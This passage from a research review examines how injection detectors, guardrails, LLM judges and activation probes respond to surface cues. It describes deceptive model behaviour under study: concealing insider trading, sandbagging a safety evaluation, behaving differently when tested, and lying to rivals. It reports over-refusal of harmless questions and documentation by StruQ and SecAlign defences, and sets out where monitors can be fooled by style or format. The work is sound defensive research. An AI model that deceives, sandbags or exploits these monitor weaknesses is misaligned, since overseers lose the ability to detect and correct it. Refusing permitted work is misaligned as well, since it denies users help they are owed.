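| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

These systems date from 2024, and some were poor detectors with or without trigger words. Deepset and Fmops flagged about two thirds of ordinary text, so trigger words can account for at most 29 points of their rates on NotInject. ProtectAIv2's rate rose by a similar amount from a much lower base. Llama Guard 3 is a general guardrail classifier, and its rate is low partly because it rarely flagged anything on this task.

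Even the rise from ordinary text to NotInject doesn't cleanly measure the response to trigger words, because sentences written to include three odd words differ from ordinary requests in other ways. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got closer to a matched edit by removing the trigger words from the three-trigger sentences.

| Detector | Ordinary benign text | Three trigger words | Same sentences, trigger words removed |
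|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAIv2, removing the trigger words undid 30 of the 40 points, so those words explain most of its false alarms. For Deepset, it undid less than one point out of 22. Something else about these sentences causes Deepset's false alarms, and nobody has identified it. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, which a detector may flag because they are broken, so the effect of the trigger words could be larger than these differences.

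The two studies disagree about LakeraGuard. Li and Liu's rate of 12.4% is 42 of the 339 sentences. Even if all 42 had three trigger words, that would be 37% of the three-trigger sentences, well below the other study's 58.5%. The model behind this commercial service may have changed between the studies, or the researchers may have set it up differently.

### Retraining against the bias

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections. To find which words it had become biased against, they ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was evidence of bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign texts from random combinations of those tokens, and the researchers added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. This is the same remedy as in 2018, except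 that the words are chosen automatically.

| Training | NotInject flagged | Ordinary benign text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data sets only | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 synthetic examples in rarer formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus 1,000 benign texts, fine-tuning only | 31.9% | 17.9% | – |
| Plus 1,000 benign texts, retrained from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

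The second row shows how easily a developer can make the problem worse. Li and Liu added the 435 examples, under 0.6% of the training set, because injections in formats such as CSV files and emails were rare in the public data. The examples raised the share of attacks caught and lowered false alarms on ordinary text, which most developers would count as a success, but they also raised false alarms on NotInject by 11 points.

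Retraining from scratch worked far better than fine-tuning the existing detector on the new texts. It also beat a standard method for discouraging shortcuts during training. That method lowered the NotInject rate to 13.3% but also cut the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

Some of the improvement on NotInject may come from similarity between the training and test sentences, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets from combinations of one to three suspicious words. The fall in false positives on ordinary benign text, from 18.6% to 14.3%, is better evidence that the method helps in general. The token check also tests only single tokens, so a detector that wrongly flags text because of a phrase, a layout or a language would pass it.

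### Alarming words and general guardrails

Newer guardrail classifiers do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard, and reported false-positive rates by number of trigger words. Each rate comes from 113 sentences.

| Guardrail | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
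| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Granite Guardian's rise, from 2 sentences to 12, is clearly more than chance. Qwen3Guard rose from 0 to 4, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if the number of trigger words made no difference. A count of zero out of 339 sentences is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, which would be high for a monitor on live traffic.

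These guardrails mainly detect harmful requests, so they may not have learned to flag the vocabulary of prompt injection. Words such as "kill" are a harder test. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Lek and colleagues report XSTest results as F1, which combines false alarms with misses:

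F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of unsafe prompts flagged, FP the number of safe prompts flagged and FN the number of unsafe prompts missed. F1 doesn't determine the false-positive rate, but it does limit it. For a given F1, false alarms are most numerous when the guardrail misses nothing, so TP = 200 and FN = 0. Solving for FP and dividing by the 250 safe prompts gives

FPR ≤ 1.6 × (1/F1 − 1)

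The same paper also used PHTest, a collection of automatically generated prompts that sound harmful, such as one about killing a mosquito. The researchers kept only the prompts that annotators had marked as harmless, so the false-positive rate on these prompts is known exactly.

| Guardrail | XSTest F1 | Highest possible FPR on XSTest | FPR on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.55% | 9.2% | 23.0% |
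| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.82% | 16.2% | 19.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 88.77% | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.41% | 21.0% | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 85.46% | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.42% | 31.8% | 6.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.92% | 40.2% | 72.1% |

WildGuard flags at most 9% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 23% of those in the other test, although both are meant to measure the same fault. XSTest is small and well known, so developers may have tuned their models on similar prompts, but the two tests also differ in style and subject. A good result on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a guardrail has stopped responding to alarming words.

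A guardrail that seldom flags anything will look free of spurious responses, so the PHTest column does not rank the guardrails either. Llama Guard 3 and 4 have low rates there, but their average F1 scores on the other benchmarks were 78% and 76%, against 85% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 2% of PHTest and had an average F1 of 36%. A fair comparison would first set every threshold to catch the same share of harmful prompts.

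### Replies blamed for their prompts

A guardrail that grades a reply usually receives the user's prompt as well, and the prompt can become an interfering feature. Lek and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one, then having the guardrail classify the reply. A guardrail that judged only the reply would give the same verdict both times.

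With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe rose by 42.4 percentage points. The increase was 30.8 points for WildGuard, 20.8 for Llama Guard 3, 14.0 for Granite Guardian, 13.2 for Llama Guard 4 and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate templates for grading prompts and replies, and their verdicts hardly changed.

This is better evidence of cross-sensitivity than any of the trigger-word tests, since the text under judgement is identical in both conditions. In use, a classifier with this problem would block a refusal or a harmless answer because the question sounded bad. Some dependence on the prompt is legitimate, as a bare "yes" can be harmless after one question and harmful after another. But the replies in this test were safe in both settings, and the separate templates of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard suggest that developers can avoid most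 of the problem with little effort.

### Two attempts to make guardrails read the whole text

LLaDA-Guard works differently from the other guardrails in the comparison. An ordinary guardrail reads the text and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, because any fragment that predicts the label is enough and the model never has to account for the rest. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and estimates how well it can fill them in under each label. Its score is

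log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and it flags the text when the score is positive. Every word contributes to the score, so a single alarming word should count for less.

The argument is only partly convincing, because a likelihood ratio still includes the cue. If an alarming word appears in 90% of unsafe texts and 10% of safe ones, its presence alone adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the score, and that is the correct amount if the training data is representative. The method can still keep the word from overwhelming the other evidence. The paper also doesn't isolate the cause of the low false-positive rates. It compares LLaDA-Guard with a version that uses the same weights but predicts the verdict directly, and average F1 is 4 points higher with the new score, but the comparison doesn't cover NotInject or PHTest.

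Another approach is to have the guardrail argue the benign case. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model called ARBITER to write the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and decide between them. The measured gains are small, although one would expect the method to help with a prompt about killing a process. Trained on WildGuard's data, ARBITER had an F1 of 89.1% on the matching test set, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard, and both scored about 82% on a different set.

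Writing out the arguments is also slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), by the same team, reports tests in which ARBITER took 9.4 seconds to reach a verdict on a single prompt. A successor that does the comparison in its internal states took 0.07 seconds with similar F1 scores, so slowness need not rule the idea out. It is harder to tell from F1 whether the approach reduces spurious responses, for the same reason as with XSTest.

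### Defences that respond to position and vocabulary

Some developers train the main model to resist prompt injection instead of adding a separate detector. StruQ uses special markers to separate the user's instruction from other data, and fine-tunes the model to follow only that instruction. SecAlign trains the model to prefer replies that ignore an injected instruction. A model trained this way learns from labelled attacks and harmless examples, as a classifier does, and its refusals work much like alarms, though it isn't a monitor in the usual sense.

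Li and colleagues suspected that these models had learned to expect attacks late in a prompt, where injected instructions usually appear. To test this, they joined two unrelated, harmless exam questions and counted how often the model refused each. The rates below are for questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering academic and professional subjects.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
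|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With Llama 3 and StruQ, accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%. Mistral with StruQ, given five questions in one prompt, refused later questions more often than earlier ones. The size of the effect leaves little doubt that position matters, but it is less clear that all of the effect is an error. These defences train a model not to obey a second instruction that arrives after the first, and a harmless second question fits that description, though a user who wants both answers still gets a false refusal.

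The evidence on vocabulary is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that a single trigger token can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but the test prompts contain three trigger words, and rises of that size occur only in the separate detectors. Of the 113 prompts, Llama 3 refused 8 without a defence, 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign, while Mistral with SecAlign refused none. The paper also attributes a loss of accuracy on exam questions to unfamiliar topics, but it has no comparison set on familiar topics, so the loss could have another cause.

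Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report a much higher rate of false refusals. Their benign test is technical documentation that uses security vocabulary legitimately, such as instructions for overriding a timeout. Llama 3 refused 70.5% of it with StruQ, 24.6% with SecAlign, and none with no defence.

The test has only 61 samples, so 70.5% means 43 refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 80%. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap between 43 refusals and none, but selection might explain part of it. The paper defines the category these samples represent as inputs that the undefended model completes and a defended model refuses. If the researchers picked samples by that rule, the undefended model had to score zero, and the 70.5% is weak evidence about refusals of ordinary documentation. The same results table gives rates of 0.2% and 0.6% for two other models,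 which are impossible with 61 samples because one refusal is 1.6%.

The refusals may also not all be responses to vocabulary. Li and Zhao gave the same models 97 ordinary tasks that required tools, such as finding a file. Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 47.4% of the tasks at the first step, before it had received any outside text, compared with 1.0% without the defence. With StruQ, the model's first action was malformed 69.1% of the time. A model this badly damaged will fail on security documentation whether or not it responds to the vocabulary. Only a comparison with matched documentation in plainer words could separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the damage.

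### False positives with debatable labels

A developer might argue that the labels on many of these false positives are open to dispute, because a stricter reader could reasonably object to instructions for bypassing a security check, even in a test environment.

If a stricter reader would relabel a share d of the benign test set, disputed labels can contribute at most d to the measured false-positive rate. Nearly all of NotInject would have to be mislabelled to explain Deepset's 94.7% rate, even though a model and human reviewers had both checked the test set. WildGuard's 23% on PHTest is also hard to attribute to disputed labels, because Lek and colleagues had already left out the prompts that annotators considered controversial.

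The objection is much stronger at low rates. WildGuard flagged 5 of the 339 NotInject sentences, and a few doubtful labels could account for all 5. Developers who aim for an FPR of 0.1% constantly face this problem, because one questionable label in a thousand is as large as the rate they want to measure. Someone then has to read each flagged example.

Paired tests are less affected by the dispute over what counts as harmful. If a guardrail passes a reply after one prompt and flags the same reply after another, at least one verdict is wrong unless the change of prompt altered how harmful the reply is. A stricter definition of harm that applied equally to both cases would raise both rates without changing the difference between them. People can still dispute whether the change of prompt altered the harm, but that is usually easier to check than whether the label is right.

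### How much style moves a safety judge

Language models that act as judges understand context better than small classifiers do, which may help them ignore surface features. On NotInject, trigger words raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by only about 4 points, which partly supports this. But research on how style affects judges of harmful content has produced very different figures.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether apologies, citations, extra length and the order of two replies affected which one language-model judges chose as safer. Apologetic wording alone skewed a judge's preferences by up to 98%, and larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

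*Style Over Substance* (September 2026) found far less sensitivity to spurious features. It placed 600 replies in nine fixed wrappers (standard wording around an otherwise unchanged reply) and gave them to eight judges. The wrappers had little effect on most judges, but a few were each sensitive to particular wrappers.

The later study compares these effects with a noise floor, which is how much a judge's verdicts vary when style is not the cause. Suppose 3% of a judge's verdicts change when it grades the same replies again. If 3% also change when a wrapper is added, the wrapper has had no visible effect, even though 18 of the 600 verdicts are different. *Compared to What?* used paraphrases to measure the noise floor in its tests of medical questions.

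The sample size limits how small an effect such a comparison can detect. If the two rates are each about 3% and come from 600 independent replies, their difference has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The direction of the changes also helps, because a wrapper that makes replies look safer moves most of the changed verdicts towards "safe". Eight judges and nine wrappers make 72 combinations, and about four of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. An apparent weakness should therefore be well above the floor, or appear again on new replies, before anyone relies on it.

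Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the different questions given to the judge. Suppose a judge gives each reply an internal harm score between 0 and 1, and an apology lowers the score by 0.1. When the judge grades one reply at a time with a threshold of 0.5, the apology changes the verdict only if the original score was between 0.5 and 0.6. If most replies are plainly safe or harmful, perhaps 3% fall in that range.

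Suppose the same judge must instead choose between two equally safe replies whose scores differ only by noise, say with a standard deviation of 0.06. Each reply wins half the time, but adding an apology to one makes it win whenever the noise is smaller than the 0.1 advantage, which happens about 95% of the time. The judge is equally sensitive to apologies in both tests, but the effect is visible in the forced choice because the replies don't differ in safety.

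The later design couldn't have found order effects, because they require at least two replies to put in order. The studies also used different judges, with more than a year of model development between them, and a fixed wrapper may be a milder change than an apology written into the reply. No one has tested any of these differences separately.

The smaller figures are more relevant to a monitor that screens replies one at a time. The larger figures matter to anyone who uses a judge to compare the safety of two models. One model may win the comparison because it apologises more, even if the judge would have passed nearly all the replies from both.

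Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined several judges into a jury, which was more robust and agreed better with human raters but was still sensitive to style. A majority vote removes a weakness that only one judge has but not one that most of the judges share, so a developer who wants to rely on a jury has to test whether its members fail on the same wrappers.

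## What probes on a model's internal activations respond to

A model's activations encode tone, format, topic and the instructions the model has received, and an activation probe can use any of these that correlate with the label in its training data. A probe might still depend less on wording than a text classifier does, because it reads the model's own computations. That would be most useful for detecting deception, since a lie and an honest answer can look the same in text.

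### How contrasting instructions produce a deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained two linear probes to detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Training such a probe requires labelled examples of deception, but it is hard to know when a model is being deceptive, so the researchers gave the model instructions or roles that called for honesty or deception.

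*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer builds the instruction-pair probe. The developer takes a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and inserts it as the model's reply after each of two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The developer records the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so the recorded part breaks off before it is clear whether the statement will be true. The developer then fits a logistic regression that predicts which prompt the model received. In use, the probe scores each token of a reply and averages the scores.

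Both versions of the reply contain the same words, so topic, vocabulary and length can't separate them, which is a strength of the design. But the prompts change more than honesty. A model told to play a deceptive person is also playing an unusual character and assigns more probability to a false ending, and its activations may reflect a different tone. All of these change with the label, so the training data doesn't determine which of them the probe uses. In some later studies, the model writes its own replies under the two instructions, so the style of the text can differ too.

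In the two-feature model from earlier, this kind of training data has ρ = 1, because the cue agrees with the label in every example. The formula gives the cue a weight of 1, the same as the target. The monitor flags about 8% of benign inputs without the cue and 50% of those with it. If the target is harder to read than the cue, with a noise variance of 4 instead of 1, the cue's weight rises to 4 and the monitor flags 75% of benign inputs with the cue.

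The role-play probe was trained on short scenarios in which a character had a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Here too, the situation and the label change together.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1% on chat unrelated to deception, the probe detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% rate was also measured only on ordinary chat, so it gives little indication of how often the probe flags honest replies that involve fiction, irony or somebody else's lie.

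### Sarcasm, role-play and recital

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both probes on replies in which the model said false things without trying to fool anyone, or repeated a lie that the user had supplied. Their paper, *Position*, calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI. In one test the model completed facts sarcastically, and in another it played a game of giving only wrong answers. In the recital test it played an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse for late work. Gupta and colleagues labelled all the replies honest, so every alarm counts as a false positive.

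| Task | Instruction-pair probe, FPR | Role-play probe, FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Answering as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

Recital and translation both reproduce a lie, yet the probes flagged recital far more often. This may be because the scores are averaged over tokens. In the paper's printed examples, the model adds a sentence or two of its own commentary to the translated or paraphrased lie, which lowers the average, while the actor's line stands alone. The low rate for the alien persona is also less reassuring than it looks, because at least some of the replies contained no falsehood. In the printed example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

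Whether all these alarms are errors depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *Position* treats deception as an attempt to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant, even when the model is playing a part, because the user is misinformed either way. Under that definition, an alarm on the peasant's claim that the eye can see evil spirits is correct. The two probes disagree so much about the peasant that one of them must be badly wrong under either definition.

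The second paper also shows how much some probes depend on the prompt. Its data set contains 8,916 replies from three models, including replies in the character of a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 others. At first, each true reply followed a default assistant prompt and each false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get full marks by reading the prompt. The researchers then inserted both replies after the same persona prompt and scored them again. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

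| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The instruction-pair probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe that hardly changed was trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so it could not have learned to use the prompt to tell them apart. The test is harsh because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely write the true answer itself. The true answer is therefore both unlikely and contrary to the instructions, and either feature could shift a probe's score in the wrong direction.

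### The choice of instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts strongly affects how well a probe performs. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and on Gemma they tried only three layers.

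With the usual instruction pair, the mean AUROC was 0.689 over ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised pairs for each data set raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs using the same data they scored. As a partial check, they chose the best pair on one half of a data set and found that it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

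These results concern ranking. The paper doesn't break down false-positive rates by instruction pair, and its evidence on false alarms is limited to individual cases. The usual probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply from the model when it played a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained with prompts about outright lies correctly did not flag that reply. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the usual probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would fit its score of 0.438 in the persona test, where the true answer breaks character.

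Changing the prompt matters much more than changing the facts, and the paper concludes from this that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. But the same result would appear if the probes responded to the role the model was playing or how far it was following orders. Two other results give some evidence for a shared deception signal. Seven control probes, built from prompts about harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play, clustered separately from the deception probes. On synthetic data for 16 kinds of deception, the probe meant for each kind ranked among the top three in 8 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. Neither result shows whether the probes respond to intent or to something else that deceptive prompts have in common.

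### Restyled replies

A direct way to test whether a probe responds to style is to change how the model talks while keeping the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions. Sachin Kumar (2026) did this with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The models answered factual questions under honest or deceptive prompts, and the probes read the activations at the last token of each answer. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic, and tested the same probes again.

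| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, plain replies | Mean AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

On the largest model, a one-line request for a different style reduced a nearly perfect probe to chance performance. Kumar's explanation is that the probes learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models overwrite those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

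The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kumar also trained a simple classifier on the words of the replies, and the paper reports scores between about 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance. The classifier should have scored higher if honest and deceptive answers differed clearly in vocabulary. This test is weak because the questions covered many subjects and word counts miss most features of style. Still, the probes may have relied less on visible style than on traces of the system prompt in the activations, which a style instruction could also disturb.

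Training on more varied replies restored most of the lost performance. Kumar added examples in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.932, respectively.

Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data, but the paper's figures suggest that the choice of layer mattered more on the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. In the original test, that model's probe read layer 27 and averaged 0.485 on the four styles that Kumar later held out. The retraining experiment used layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain replies averaged 0.921. Training on varied styles raised the average to 0.983, so about seven eighths of the apparent recovery came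 with the change of layer. Kumar selected the new layer during the experiment with styled data. A developer with only plain replies might not have found it, because both layers separate plain replies almost perfectly.

### Detecting the instruction without the lie

Models don't always lie when told to. In Kumar's data, between 29 and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive gave the correct answer, so the data can be used to test whether the probe responds to the lie or to the instruction. After a deceptive prompt, the probe separated correct replies from the honest examples about as well as it separated lies. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 for lies and 0.998 for correct replies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

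Lies and failed attempts both score above nearly all the honest replies, so their AUROCs would look the same even if lies scored somewhat higher. Comparing the two groups directly would reveal any such difference. When used as an alarm, though, the probe clearly responds to the instruction. Kumar points out that this might still be useful for catching a model operating under deceptive orders.

A lie detector with a high overall score may be much less useful for a model that deceives on its own initiative. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on an 8-billion and a 70-billion Llama model. For about 91% of the 8-billion model's deceptive test replies, and 96% of the larger model's, the researchers had inserted an instruction to deceive. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.90 and 1.00 on those replies,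 but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without being told to. This weakness had little effect on the averages because spontaneous deception was so rare in the test set.

### Harmful-request probes and the form of the request

Probes for harmful requests face a similar problem, because the standard collections of harmful and harmless prompts differ in form as well as content. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of these collections, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%, so surface features are enough to separate the collections, though this doesn't show that the probes used them.

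To test whether the probes detected harm, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A probe that detected harm would have classified the rewritten prompts as harmless. Instead, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points, to between 8 and 37%, which means the probes flagged 63 to 92% of these prompts as harmful.

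GPT-4o then reworded and restructured the harmless prompts, and the probes passed between 83 and 100% of them. Form is therefore the most likely cause of the false alarms, although free paraphrasing changes other things too. Vocabulary also mattered. The probes had false-positive rates of 40 to 80% on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. Most of the guardrail classifiers flag less than a third of the same prompts, according to the limits worked out earlier from F1 scores.

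The same dependence causes missed detections. Probes trained on one collection of harmful prompts often failed on another:

| Model | Harmful prompts used in training | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% |

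A probe that had learned even a vague idea of harm would not have a catch rate near zero. The probe likely learned to tell questions from commands instead. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the benign prompts in these experiments came from Alpaca, which is mostly commands. AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly commands, so a probe that treated questions as harmful and commands as harmless would flag almost nothing in them.

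The probes may still have responded partly to harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a probe's score is T + αN, where T is harm and N is the form of the request. Removing the harm lowers the score, but the probe still flags the prompt if the form alone is enough to pass the threshold. Accuracy at one threshold can't distinguish this probe from one that responds only to form. Some verdicts did change when the harm was removed, so at least part of the score probably depended on the harm or on the words that expressed it.

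Training data explains much of the difference between these probes and the ones companies have developed for use. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 6.71% of benign cybersecurity questions. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but activation probes clearly don't have to produce false-positive rates of 63 to 92%.

### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

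Some researchers use probes to measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability matters because a model might behave better in tests than in real use. The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with four lettered options, so the probe may detect the layout rather than evaluation awareness.

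Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing format with context. Benchmark questions came from three well-known tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and deployment prompts came from real chats with users. A language model rewrote suitable chat prompts in benchmark format without saying that they were part of a test. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from a data set of dialogues. The table gives the share of each group that the probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluation:

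| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded to format, flagging user prompts that looked like benchmark questions and missing evaluation prompts that didn't. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark and chat prompts used in training. Formal language can't explain it either, because rewriting the chat prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

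Paired training used all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The false alarm rate on benchmark-style user prompts fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. This clearly reduces the format problem, but it is weaker evidence that the new probe recognises evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from one data set, so a probe could score 100% on them by recognising that data set. An opening line that one friend might say to another is also not an obvious example of evaluation. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use for evaluation. This suggests that the paired probe learned something narrower than evaluation in general, though it is not decisive, because a harmful request may contain no sign that it comes from a benchmark.

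Models also rely on format when asked directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 32 open models classify the same four groups of prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.622. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on an earlier set of chat transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts. Probes had AUROCs above 0.98, even under rewrites that reduced the models' own judgements to below chance. Adding directions to the activations also changed behaviour on three tasks, while random directions had no such effect. The model therefore probably uses these directions for something, but this doesn't establish that they represent evaluation, since a direction for benchmark format could also affect behaviour.

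### No signal or a mixed signal

These failures could mean that the probes detect only cues and contain no information about their targets, or that they respond to both, in which case more varied training can remove the response to cues and keep the rest. Holding the cues fixed helps distinguish these explanations. If a probe has no target signal, it should then score about 0.5, and retraining it on data in which the cues vary independently of the target shouldn't help.

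A truth probe can score far below 0.5 because it detects the answer the model is expected to give rather than the truth, though such scores are sometimes taken as a sign that the model has hidden the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a small game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earns a reward for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and for reporting its opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to exactly 1.

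A Gemma 2 9B model learned to lie to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000 for the true bit. The probe couldn't have done this by combining the expected answer with the speaker's role, because the bit is 1 when the model should tell an ally 1 or a rival 0, and no weighted sum of those two features produces that pattern. The activations therefore still contained information about the true bit.

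A developer with only honest examples couldn't have told which kind of probe they had. On Llama 3.1 8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986. The gain may not come only from separating the labels, because the probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples. The probe may also have simply detected a copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. In a harder version that required inferring the bit, none of the models Jayabahu tested deceived reliably.

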